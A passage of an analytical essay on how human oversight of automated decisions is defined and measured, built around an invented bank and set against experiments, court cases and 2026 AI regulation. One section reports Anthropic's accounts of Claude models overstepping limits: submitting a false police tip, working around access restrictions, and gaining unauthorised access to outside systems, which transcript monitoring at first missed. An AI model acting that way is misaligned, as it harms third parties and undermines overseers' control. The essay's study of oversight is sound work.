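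The stated role of a human overseer can still be a pretence. Crootof and colleagues warn that professions sometimes defend their jobs by claiming that only they can catch a machine's errors. Wanting to protect jobs is not shameful, but if the worry is errors, better software may be cheaper. Goldenfein doubts that human oversight improves performance and thinks its benefits for human agency and accountability are also hard to demonstrate.

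### Where a person is essential

When the purpose of oversight is to correct errors, act in emergencies, slow a system down or avoid shared mistakes, whether the overseer should be human depends on how well humans do the job compared with software. The answer may differ between systems and change as software improves. Salgado-Criado is right about these purposes, which make up most of what he means by oversight.

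Accountability requires a person however good the software becomes, as do the strong version of dignity, the protection of jobs and, at least in the courts, input legitimacy. Giving reasons only sometimes requires one. A program can help a refused applicant who only wants to know which figure to correct, but an applicant who wants somebody to defend the refusal needs a person.

These purposes do not all require a person in the same role. At the bank, the board can set the limits and answer for the results, an employee can hear applicants who ask for a person, and software can do much of the monitoring. But if the bank removed the lending manager, the board would be answering for a monitor it looked at once a quarter. The bank would need someone who understood the monitor and could switch it off; otherwise the board would be accountable for something nobody at the bank controlled.

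## Measuring whether oversight works

A bank choosing between human reviewers and checking software needs to know how many errors each would catch. A definition of oversight doesn't provide those numbers, so the bank has to turn the definition into an operational measure, which is a procedure for finding them.

A procedure for measuring whether oversight works must define what counts as an error. A bank's refusal of a loan may be wrong because the file records the applicant's wages incorrectly, because it breaks the bank's own lending rules, or because the applicant would have repaid. Each kind of error needs different evidence, and there may be none for the last. The bank must also decide who judges whether a decision was wrong and what to compare the results with. Langer and colleagues suggest comparing a system's performance with and without oversight. They also suggest measuring the overseers'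 knowledge, motivation and mental workload, the costs, and the time it takes to resolve a problem.

The right measure depends on whose work the bank is judging. For a reviewer, an obvious measure is the share of wrong decisions they correct. The lending manager doesn't handle individual loans, so a better measure is how long a fault lasts before the manager notices it and has it repaired.

### The EDPS checklist

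EU institutions can assess their own oversight with the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, published in May 2026. One part applies to any system whose decisions or recommendations may affect people, and the other applies where operators can suspend the system or disregard its decisions. Most of the roughly 40 boxes concern working arrangements, such as a maximum workload for each shift and the authority to halt the system without fear of reprisal. Five items would produce figures for the bank about the oversight itself. The checklist does not include the weaknesses in the right-hand column.

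| Measure | What the bank would record | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Error detection rate | The share of wrong decisions that reviewers correct | Errors nobody knows about |
| Override frequency | The share of decisions that reviewers change | Whether the changes were right |
| Reaction time | How long operators take to respond, on average | Whether they read the file |
| Sampled logs | The results of auditing, for example, 10% of past decisions, including both approvals and refusals | Errors the auditors can't recognise either |
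| Planted anomalies | Reviewers' accuracy and speed on test cases added to the queue | Kinds of error nobody thought to plant |

The EDPS sets no target values and warns that the checklist is not a formal test of compliance. It also thinks that an organisation should not deploy a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly. A high override frequency could therefore mean that the bank has diligent reviewers, a bad system, or both. *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary on the checklist by the law firm DLA Piper, points out that a system with almost no overrides may be excellent, or its users may rely on it too much.

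In the same checklist, the EDPS also recommends testing from time to time how operators decide without the system, which could help to separate these explanations. If the bank's reviewers reach the same decisions whether or not they can see the system's answer, their agreement with it is probably not automation bias. If they refuse far more applicants after seeing the word "refuse", the bank has a reason to worry, although some reviewers may be right to change their minds.

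### Two teams that both override 3%

Suppose 500 of the bank's 10,000 decisions in a month are wrong, and the bank tries two review teams on the same files. Each team changes 300 decisions. Team A's 300 include 200 of the wrong ones, while Team B's include only 15.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Override frequency | 3% | 3% |
| Wrong decisions corrected | 200 of 500 (40%) | 15 of 500 (3%) |
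| Right decisions changed | 100 of 9,500 (about 1%) | 285 of 9,500 (3%) |
| Wrong decisions at the end | 400 | 770 |

A loan decision is yes or no, so every change either removes an error or creates one. Team A removes 200 errors and creates 100, reducing the total from 500 to 400. Team B removes 15 and creates 285 because it changes right and wrong decisions at the same rate, like the random reviewer described earlier.

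A team reduces the number of errors only if more than half of its changes are right. This is hard because right decisions outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1. If a team caught 40% of the errors, like Team A, but changed 3% of the right decisions, like Team B, it would correct 200 errors and introduce 285. The bank would end up with 585 errors instead of 500.

### Sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory is psychologists' standard method for analysing such results. They developed it for people who must pick out a faint signal from background noise. Gaube and colleagues apply it to human oversight, where an overseer looks for cues that something is wrong. The cues must be available in time, and the overseer must notice them and interpret them correctly. The interpretation depends partly on how bad the overseer thinks it would be to miss a problem or to intervene unnecessarily.

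One model of review assumes that every file looks more or less suspicious to the reviewer. Wrong decisions look more suspicious than right ones on average, but the two groups overlap. The reviewer's sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the difference between the two groups' average suspiciousness, measured in standard deviations. The reviewer's threshold, or criterion, is how suspicious a file must look before the reviewer changes the decision. Reviewers may miss many errors because they are careless, which lowers their sensitivity, or because they are too reluctant to change decisions, which raises their threshold.

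*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, gives the formula for sensitivity:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of wrong decisions that the team changes, and the false-alarm rate is the share of right ones that it changes. The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and smaller shares become negative. For Team A, z(40%) is −0.253 and z(1.05%) is −2.307, so d′, the difference between them, is about 2.05. For Team B, both shares are 3%, so d′ is 0, which means the team can't tell right decisions from wrong ones.

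High sensitivity does not guarantee a good result. Suppose Team C is as sensitive as Team A but has a much lower threshold, and changes any decision that looks more like a typical wrong one than a typical right one. It would catch about 85% of the errors but also change about 15% of the right decisions. The bank would be left with about 1,520 errors, three times as many as if nobody had reviewed anything. A bank that looked only at detection rates would still prefer Team C to Team A. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* says more generally that a test that scores only hits "rewards suspicion".

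The best threshold depends on how common errors are and how much each kind of mistake matters. If missing a wrong decision is as bad as changing a right one, a team with Team A's sensitivity can reduce errors to about 395 at best, so Team A's threshold is nearly ideal. If missing a wrong decision is five times as bad, the team should change about 770 decisions instead of 300. The bank has to decide how much an applicant's loss counts, because it can't get the figure of five from its data.

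*Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses a similar model to study how people take advice from AI. A general tendency to accept the AI's advice improves results when the AI is more accurate than the person, but can worsen them when the person is more accurate. Some deference to an accurate system is therefore good judgement rather than automation bias.

Two groups of reviewers may also make the same number of errors but different kinds. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), which compares AI that recommends an answer with AI that helps people assess hypotheses, warns that a recommendation can change how much evidence people demand before deciding. The bank's reviewers might need little evidence to confirm a refusal but a great deal to approve a loan against the system's advice. An overall error rate would not show this difference, so the bank should calculate hits and false alarms separately for refusals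 and approvals.

### Errors that nobody knows about

These calculations assume that the bank knows which 500 decisions were wrong. It usually doesn't, especially for refused applicants, who never get the chance to repay.

Counting only the errors that come to light overstates the share that reviewers catch. Suppose that Team A corrects 200 of 500 wrong decisions and that appeals later reveal another 50. The bank could report that its reviewers caught 200 of 250 errors, or 80%, when they actually caught 40%. The reported figure would be even higher if fewer people appealed.

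Auditing a sample of the logs gives a more reliable figure. If the bank checked a random 10% of the decisions after Team A's review, it would expect to find about 40 errors among the 1,000 files. After Team B's review, it would expect about 77. That difference is large enough to tell the teams apart, provided that the auditors can recognise an error. They can compare the recorded wages with a payslip, but they can't find out whether someone with an accurate file would have repaid. The audit therefore has to define an error as a decision that rests on false information or breaks the bank's rules.

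The bank can avoid the problem by planting errors itself. It adds 50 cases with decisions it knows to be wrong and counts how many the reviewers catch. If they catch 20, the detection rate is 40%. With only 50 cases, however, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 28% to 54%, so the test can't distinguish a team that catches a third of errors from one that catches half. With 200 planted errors and the same detection rate, the interval would narrow to about 33–47%.

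The bank can also use this result to estimate how many real errors there were. If reviewers catch 40% of errors, and a second team checks the 300 overrides and confirms that 200 corrected real errors, there were probably about 500 errors in total. Given the interval above, the number could be from about 370 to 720.

All of this depends on the planted errors being about as hard to spot as the real ones. If the bank planted only obvious errors, such as applicants aged 150, its reviewers could catch them all and might still miss every part-time worker whose wages the system had recorded as zero. Reviewers who know about the tests may also learn to recognise the planted files. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends including material that is surprising but correct, so that people can't score well by objecting to everything unusual. At the bank, this might be a sound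 loan to someone with an odd employment history.

Small tests can also make d′ infinite. This happens, for example, when a reviewer catches 10 out of 10 planted errors, a hit rate of 100%. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number caught and 1 to the total, so the reviewer's hit rate becomes 10.5 out of 11, or about 95%.

The EDPS would allow such tests only if they don't harm operators' performance or affect individuals. The bank would therefore have to use invented applicants and remove them from the queue before decisions about them affected its accounts or anyone's credit record.

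### What experiments have found

The largest recent experiment on loans and hiring comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory AI system. Their conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, describes the design.

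They first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to play the applicants. Each had five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as possible, as a stand-in for job performance. Each also received a loan of 100 units of play money, which grew to 300, and chose how much to pay back. The researchers used the results to train two kinds of AI system. The "generic" kind considered gender and nationality, and favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" kind ignored both.

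Next, 1,411 professionals in banking and human resources each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to lend to or hire. Of the professionals, 460 had no AI, 474 had advice from the fair AI and 477 had advice from the generic AI. The researchers told the generic AI group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate. The professionals earned more if the applicants they chose had repaid more or performed well.

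The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one. Without AI, they tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair AI, the gender bias disappeared but the preference for Germans remained. With the generic AI, they discriminated against women and Italians, despite the warning that the system might discriminate.

Even when the AI clearly recommended one applicant, the professionals chose that person only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice, and the groups with AI earned no more than the group without it. The professionals therefore rejected much of the useful advice and still absorbed some of the bias. A bank that measured only how often its staff disagreed with the system might have mistaken the low rate of agreement for healthy scepticism.

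The experiment's clear strengths are that its participants were professionals and had money at stake. But adding up numbers is very different from doing a job, and nobody's real loan depended on the results. The participants also chose the applicants, so under the operations-management definition they were part of the control system. Nobody had the lending manager's job of watching the totals, where the shift against women would have been visible. The experiment therefore provides evidence about people who decide with AI advice, but little evidence about how well a manager above them would do.

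Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that organisations should monitor outcomes after people intervene and review overrides for bias. Suppose that 5,000 men and 5,000 women apply to the bank, and the software approves 60% of each. The reviewers then turn 150 wrong refusals into approvals, 120 for men and 30 for women. Every change is correct, but men's approval rate is now 1.8 percentage points higher than women's. If the software had wrongly refused as many women as men, the reviewers must have been better at spotting the men's cases. Testing the software or counting corrected errors would not reveal this disparity.

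In interviews afterwards, 13 of the participants generally put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right, which makes it hard to improve. Measurement can help if the bank gives the results to its reviewers as well as their managers.

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that combinations of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. *Human oversight of AI*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, reviews this kind of research and concludes that where AI systems exceed human expertise, people may gain slightly from working with them but tend to make the AI's results less accurate. That is a serious problem for a reviewer whose only job is to correct errors. The meta-analysis averages over many different tasks, though, and older experiments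 become a poorer guide to how much a reviewer can add as AI systems improve.

How people combine their judgement with the system's may matter as much as how good their own judgement is. *Beyond AI advice* argues that combining independent judgements by people and AI is more accurate than showing people the AI's advice first. The bank could try this by having reviewers decide a sample of cases before they see the system's answer, which would also show how well they judge cases without it.

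*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI system's grading of student tests. They had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to work out where the AI was weak, or to concentrate on borderline grades. The workshops were meant to produce ideas for better software, so they can't show which approach catches more errors. But they suggest that the share of files a reviewer opens is a poor measure of the review's usefulness, even though the lawfulness of an individual decision may depend on whether someone opened that file.

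There is still little direct evidence on some of the questions that matter most to banks and employers. Kaya and Bogers (2026) note that despite much research on fairness in hiring algorithms, few studies compare the fairness of hiring decisions made by people, by AI and by people with AI support.

### How long a problem goes unnoticed

Time to detection is the time from when a problem begins to when an overseer finds it. An error caught after two months counts as detected, but it may have done far more harm than one caught the same day.

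Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases in which its model Claude did things on real websites that it should not have done, such as submitting a sensitive form and working around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

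On 18 July, a model called Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information about one of them. The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam. Mitchell's *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) cites a report that Anthropic took more than two months to discover the tip.

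Reaction time, as the EDPS uses the term, would not include such a delay. If Anthropic's staff had responded an hour after finding the tip, their reaction time would have been one hour, even though detection had taken over two months. The false tip seems to have done little damage because the website had marked it as spam, but a similar delay at a bank might do more harm. If the fault involving part-time workers' wages causes 500 wrong refusals a month, it would cause more than 1,300 in 81 days.

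Time to detection is also a limited measure, because it covers only the problems that somebody finds. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concerns tests in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected it to the internet. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of the model's activity and identified three incidents. In August, while preparing files for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, staff came across a set of transcripts that the search had missed. These contained a fourth incident, from January. An average time to detection calculated in July would have left out this incident, which took about seven months to find.

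Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found all four known incidents and no others as severe. The known incidents tested the search much as planted errors would, but with only four, the 95% interval for its detection rate runs from about 51% to 100%. The people who designed the search also already knew about these incidents.

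### What the numbers leave out

Every figure above depends on the bank's own standards. Suppose that the bank has a rule against lending to part-time workers. A reviewer who overturns the refusal of a reliable part-time worker is then scored as making a false alarm, while a colleague who lets the refusal stand is scored as correct. The better reviewers are at applying an unfair rule, the better their scores will be. The bank could change the rule and recalculate, but the scores can't show that it should. They also can't establish that 400 remaining errors are few enough. The lawyers in Langer and colleagues' seminar concluded that any threshold for "sufficient" oversight requires a normative judgement.

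The numbers also don't measure whether anyone listened to the person affected. An applicant may ring the bank to explain a gap in their employment, be told that the decision is final, and never find out why. If the refusal was correct, no count of errors will include this. The EDPS checklist covers whether people have accessible ways to appeal, but a bank can meet that item without giving anyone a proper hearing. The bank could also survey applicants, but they might give excellent ratings to a friendly employee who has no power to change anything.

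Motives are just as hard to measure. Sterz and colleagues set four conditions for an effective overseer. A planted error can test two of them, whether a reviewer has the knowledge and the power to correct a mistake. It is a much weaker test of a third, fitting intentions, because a reviewer who suspects a test may behave well only until it is over.

Measurement can also change the behaviour it is supposed to record. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. If the bank requires its reviewers to override 3% of decisions, a reviewer at 2% on the last day of the month may change sound decisions to make up the difference. If it sets a maximum instead, reviewers may leave errors uncorrected once they reach it. The targets in Australia's Robodebt scheme had a similar effect.

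Combining several measures makes this harder to get away with. A reviewer who changes decisions at random to meet a quota will do badly when someone checks the overrides. The bank can also use some of the results only to improve training and caseloads, so that nobody's pay depends on them. But even a sensible-looking target can backfire. A lending manager whose bonus depends on a short average time to detection has a reason not to look for old faults, because finding one would raise the average.

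## How the definition shapes oversight institutions

A bank that has chosen a definition of oversight must then turn it into jobs, powers and working hours. Suppose the invented bank has no overseers yet, and four advisers each design its oversight around a different definition.

An adviser who defines oversight as checking decisions would have people review every case. At five minutes each, 10,000 cases a month would take about 833 hours, or five full-time reviewers. One who defines it as control of the control system would appoint a manager with independent data and the power to suspend the software. The manager's team would audit a random 10% of decisions, which would take 250 hours a month at 15 minutes each.

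If oversight is a safeguard for individuals, the bank needs an appeals body. At 25 minutes each, the 400 appeals a month assumed earlier would take about 167 hours. If oversight is answerability, the bank needs a named person who sets limits on what the software may do, revises them based on the results, and explains what went wrong. That work might take 20 hours a month.

| Design | Main power | Hours a month | How the bank would judge the work | What it misses |
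|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case review | To change a decision | 833 | Wrong decisions corrected | Patterns across many files |
| System audit | To suspend or change the software | 250 | Time taken to find and repair faults | Most errors in the 9,000 files nobody reads |
| Appeals body | To overturn a refusal | 167 | Whether applicants get a fair and prompt hearing | People who don't appeal, and wrong approvals |
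| Named person | To set and revise limits | 20 | Whether the limits and explanations stand up | Errors within the limits, and anything nobody reports |

### One fault under four designs

Suppose the system starts recording part-time workers' wages as zero, causing 500 wrong refusals a month. Each of the five reviewers gets about 95 files a day, about five of them with the fault. Five minutes may be enough to notice a payslip that contradicts the recorded income, so the reviewers might correct many of the refusals. But nobody has the job of asking why the same correction keeps coming up, so they could go on making it for years.

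The audit team's sample should include about 50 of the 500 cases. If the team compares recorded wages with payslips, it should soon see the pattern, and the manager can suspend automatic refusals of part-time workers until someone repairs the fault. A rarer fault that affected 20 applicants a month would have about a 12% chance of not appearing in the sample at all, and two odd files might not look like a pattern. The audit also does nothing for people outside the sample unless the bank reopens their cases.

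If one in ten of the wrongly refused part-time workers appeals, the appeals body can correct 50 refusals, but the other 450 will stand. It will probably not hear from people the bank wrongly approved, since they have little reason to complain until they fall behind on repayments.

The named person would catch the fault only if the limits covered it. A rule that suspends the system when part-time workers' approval rate drops by five percentage points would work well, but someone would have to think of part-time workers beforehand. Even if the limits missed the fault, the applicants would know who owed them an explanation.

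Using the audit, the appeals body and the named person together would take the bank about 437 hours a month, roughly half the time case review takes. In the EU, the bank could do this only where data protection law permits solely automated decisions. The combination would also depend on people sharing information. Fifty successful appeals from part-time workers, for example, would be strong evidence of a fault, but the audit team could use them only if someone passed them on.

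### Police patrols and fire alarms

Political scientists had a similar argument about the US Congress in the 1980s. Critics complained that Congress neglected its duty to oversee government agencies. Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz replied in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984) that the critics were looking for only one kind of oversight. In "police-patrol" oversight, Congress takes the initiative and checks a sample of an agency's activities for violations. In "fire-alarm" oversight, it sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine an agency's decisions, complain about them and seek a remedy.

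McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators sensibly prefer fire alarms to patrols. Legislators who patrol spend much of their time on things that bother nobody, and still miss violations outside their sample. With fire alarms, other people do much of the work of looking for problems, and legislators can take credit for responding.

The bank's audit is police-patrol oversight, and its appeals body is fire-alarm oversight. The case for fire-alarm oversight is weaker here than in Congress's oversight of agencies, because an interest group can follow an agency for years, whereas a refused applicant sees only one decision and can't tell whether the bank treats other part-time workers the same way.

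Alarms can also mislead the bank about where the problem is. Suppose the bank wrongly refuses 100 full-time workers, of whom 20% appeal, and 400 part-time workers, of whom only 5% appeal because they have less time or less confidence. It will get 20 justified appeals from each group and may conclude that both are equally affected. Letting consumer groups complain on behalf of many applicants would help, and would be closer to what McCubbins and Schwartz had in mind. The bank would still need a patrol to find wrongly refused applicants when nobody complains.

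### What a board has to know

Patrols and alarms achieve little if the people in charge never hear the results. The courts of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, require directors to make a good-faith effort to have a system that reports important risks and breaches of the law to the board. Directors also must not knowingly ignore its warnings. Lawyers call this the Caremark duty, after a 1996 case about a health-care company that paid about $250 million following an investigation into its payments to doctors.

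The duty is fairly easy to satisfy. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), shareholders sued the directors of AmSouth, a bank that had paid $50 million in fines and penalties because its staff failed to report suspicious transactions. The Delaware Supreme Court rejected the claim because the directors had set up a reasonable reporting system, even though it had not prevented the failure.

In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the same court allowed a claim to proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. The shareholders alleged that the board had no committee for food safety and no regular process for hearing about it, although managers had received worrying test results for years.

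This duty is close to the operations-management definition of oversight. Directors have to make sure that the company controls the safety of its ice cream and tells them about problems, but they don't have to inspect the ice cream themselves. The duty covers less than Salgado-Criado would want. In 2009 a Delaware court treated losses on subprime mortgages as a business risk and refused to hold Citigroup's directors liable for failing to foresee them. If the invented bank were a Delaware company, its directors would need some way to hear about unlawful discrimination, but they would probably not be liable for a scoring model that merely lost money.

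Shareholders normally bring these claims on the company's behalf, so any damages go to the company and a refused applicant gets nothing. A quarterly report on the legal risks of automated lending would probably satisfy the duty, even if the board took three months to learn about the wage fault.

### Proof before adoption

A board may receive regular reports about a safeguard that doesn't work. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 policies from around the world and concluded that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them.

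Green argues that such policies also do harm by reassuring the public that a flawed algorithm is safe and by shifting blame from the leaders who chose it to the staff who operate it. After facial recognition software led police in Detroit to arrest the wrong man, both the companies behind it and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief said the software was wrong 96% of the time.

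Green finds a contradiction in a 2016 ruling by the Wisconsin Supreme Court. The court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, during sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. It then upheld a man's sentence, reasoning that the lower court would have imposed the same one without the program. Green argues that courts have no reason to use the program if it may never change a sentence, and that if it may, the court should have examined more closely whether it was good enough.

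Green uses "human oversight" to mean human judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular prediction or decision. His criticism therefore applies to the bank's case reviewers much more than to its audit team or appeals body. His remedy, which he calls institutional oversight, would count as human oversight under a broader definition.

Green's proposal has two stages. Before an agency uses an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, it must justify the choice in writing. Green would ban some uses, such as police facial recognition. For other uses, the agency must consider how trustworthy the algorithm is and how much the decision depends on individual discretion. It must also show that any human oversight it proposes works. Green suggests starting with cheap experiments on lay people, then testing the staff who will do the job, and monitoring the oversight after adoption.

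In the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the agency's report and decides whether to approve the algorithm. One of his models is an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before using surveillance technology.

Most importantly, Green would shift the burden of proof to the agency by presuming that human oversight is ineffective until the agency shows otherwise. A public lender that wanted to rely on five case reviewers would have to show beforehand that they could catch enough errors in five minutes per file. If it couldn't, it would have to improve the software, find another safeguard or leave the decisions to people.

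This could do harm where people already decide badly. Suppose loan officers get 6% of 10,000 monthly decisions wrong, while software with reviewers would get 4% wrong. Delaying the software for a year of tests and hearings would then lead to 2,400 extra wrong decisions. Green would generally keep human decision-making in doubtful cases, which puts a lighter burden of proof on the officers than on the software. An agency could prevent some of these errors by testing the officers too, and by approving the software quickly if it clearly does better.

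He argues for public approval however well overseers perform, because some algorithms are unjust even when accurate, and effective overseers would make such systems harder to oppose. An experiment can't settle whether police should use facial recognition, so somebody with democratic authority has to decide.

### Designing for overseers who may fail

Green wants evidence that overseers can do their job. Laux agrees, but also worries about overseers who have reasons not to do it. He borrows an idea from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that democracies earn trust by building distrust into their institutions. Elections and independent courts, for example, guard against incompetent or corrupt officials. Laux condenses Sztompka's twelve principles into six for AI oversight.

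| Principle | What it could mean at the bank |
|---|---|
| Justification | The bank tests its overseers and gives reasons for relying on them |
| Periodical mandates | An outside auditor has to leave after three years |
| Collective decisions | Three people decide difficult appeals |
| Limited competence of institutions | The appeals body can't change the lending rules, and a second auditor can check the first |
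| Justiciability and accountability | Applicants can challenge decisions before a court or regulator |
| Transparency | The bank publishes how people review its decisions and how well they do it |

These principles can conflict. Rotation makes auditors less dependent on a client's goodwill, but an auditor who leaves after three years takes away knowledge that may have needed two years to acquire. Laux accepts this trade-off and suggests combining some rotation with a minimum standard of competence. He expects the six principles to guard more reliably against bad incentives than against incompetence.

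Laux notes that groups can amplify their members' errors. The AI Act requires two people to confirm biometric matches, which Laux thinks will almost always be too few to improve a group's judgement. If three independent reviewers are each right 80% of the time, a majority vote will be right about 90% of the time. But a pair can be useful when both must agree before anyone acts. If each independently confirms 20% of false matches, together they will confirm only 4%. However, if each also misses 20% of true matches, together they will miss 36%. The best number of reviewers therefore depends on which mistake is worse. Adding reviewers does not help if they all rely on the same faulty record.

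Laux also suggests that competition between oversight providers could be effective. That seems right if a regulator chooses the provider, but a bank choosing its own may prefer the one that finds the fewest problems. Laux designed his principles mainly for public institutions, and a private bank would need an unusually self-critical board to adopt them all voluntarily.

### Layers that pass problems on

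Gaube and colleagues try to combine the traditions. They define human oversight as a deliberate "human activity with the goal of sufficiently mitigating risks" when someone uses an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. Gaube and colleagues take the cycle of monitoring and intervening from cybernetics, as Salgado-Criado does, and their requirements for successful intervention build on the philosophical work of Sterz and colleagues.

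Gaube and colleagues consider oversight effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe. Overseers can do this by taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, or, most ambitiously, working with it so well that the combination outperforms both the person and the system alone. The bank should specify which of these it expects. Taking over, for example, requires staff who can still assess a loan without the software, and Gaube and colleagues warn that relying on AI can erode that skill.

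Their scheme has real-time, systemic and compliance layers. The bank's case reviewers belong to the real-time layer and its audit team to the systemic layer. People in one layer can pass problems to another. In one of their examples, a radiologist corrects a report written by an AI tool, and a clinical lead suspends the tool for the affected conditions and tells the vendor. The bank's reviewer would likewise correct the refusal of a part-time worker's application and report the wage fault, and the manager would suspend similar refusals. Such reports fix the main weakness of case review if the reviewers have time to write them and the manager reads them.

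The appeals body doesn't fit neatly into any of the layers. Complaints can help the other overseers find faults, but because the test of effectiveness is about harm, a fair hearing that ends in a correct refusal counts for little. Explaining a harm afterwards, as the named person does, also counts for little because it doesn't reduce the harm. The framework therefore combines the traditions well where they share the aim of reducing risk, and less well where the legal or philosophical ones have other aims.

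### Illinois and the White House accord

Some of these ideas now appear in rules for the companies that develop the most powerful AI models. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which became law in July 2026, applies its main duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 2028, these developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the Act is similar to California's and New York's laws, except that only Illinois requires such an audit.

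The auditor must assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the developer has appointed senior staff to implement them and given those staff enough power. This is close to the operations-management definition, because the auditor checks the developer's controls and doesn't have to test the AI itself. The developer sets its own risk thresholds, so it could get a good report for following a framework that is too lenient.

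The auditor can only recommend improvements, so the audit alone is not oversight even in the minimal sense. The state's Attorney General can enforce the Act's main duties by seeking penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, including when a developer breaks its own framework. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue. Together, the auditor and the Attorney General oversee the developer through its controls.

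The Act also includes fire alarms. Members of the public can report critical safety incidents, but state officials only have to review the reports that developers submit. Staff who deal with such risks can report dangers anonymously within the company. The company must share those reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with anyone a report accuses. This resembles the reporting system that Delaware's courts expect, and directors who received such a report could hardly claim they didn't know about the danger.

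One part of the Act's definition of catastrophic risk covers cyberattacks and certain crimes that a model commits with "no meaningful human oversight". The Act doesn't define that phrase, so a developer might argue that this part doesn't apply if an employee clicked "approve" before an attack without reading anything.

The federal arrangement is a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump published on 29 September 2026. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, and explains that the accord uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. The companies agreed to four layers of oversight, which Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes as internal controls, internal audits, external audits and board scrutiny.

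In December the companies and the administration's AI task force set a deadline of 31 December for the companies to hire external auditors, and dates in January for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The auditors may therefore start work before anyone has settled the standards they are supposed to apply. Reuters reports that the companies also agreed to form internal safety teams by the end of December.

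The four layers resemble nested control loops with the board at the top, so the accord also fits the operations-management definition best. What the external auditors will oversee is less clear. The phrase "monitor model safety" suggests that they will examine the AI, but the planned standards for internal controls suggest an examination of how each company manages it. The two jobs need different skills, since someone who can make a model misbehave in a test may not know how to find out whether a safety team's objections ever delay a release.

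Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as nonbinding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine reports that the White House is considering making the commitments binding. Unless it does, the companies will decide whether to correct the problems auditors find.

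Neither arrangement does much for individuals. The Illinois Act creates no right for an injured person to sue over a violation, and a voluntary accord is unlikely to create one.

### Dependence, gaps and missing powers

Oversight is weak when overseers depend on the people they check. Illinois forbids a developer and its auditor to have a financial interest in each other, and forbids fees that depend on the audit's results. But the developer still chooses the auditor and can replace it the next year. Laux warns that auditors may be lenient with powerful clients to win repeat commissions, and the risk is greater when there are few clients. If the accord's six signatories were the whole market, an auditor could lose a sixth of its potential customers by writing one harsh report. Rotating auditors would help, and so would letting the state choose them. The Act already makes large developers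 share the state's costs of administering it, so a similar fee could pay for audits.

Overseers can also depend on others for information. The bank's audit team needs independent data because the software's records show the wages as zero. In Illinois, developers must give auditors the materials they reasonably need, but may restrict note-taking and copying to protect trade secrets or public safety. These restrictions are understandable if the documents describe dangerous capabilities, but they make the auditor's work harder to check later.

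Adding overseers can create gaps if each relies on the others. Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring process and found that responsibility could become diffuse between two formally appointed overseers. Suppose the bank makes 400 wrong decisions and two independent teams would each catch 75% of them. Together they would miss about 25. If each team relaxes because it trusts the other, and catches only half, together they would miss about 100, as many as one careful team would miss alone. Laws can create gaps too. Laux and Ruschemeier found one between providers and deployers in the AI Act's provision on automation bias.

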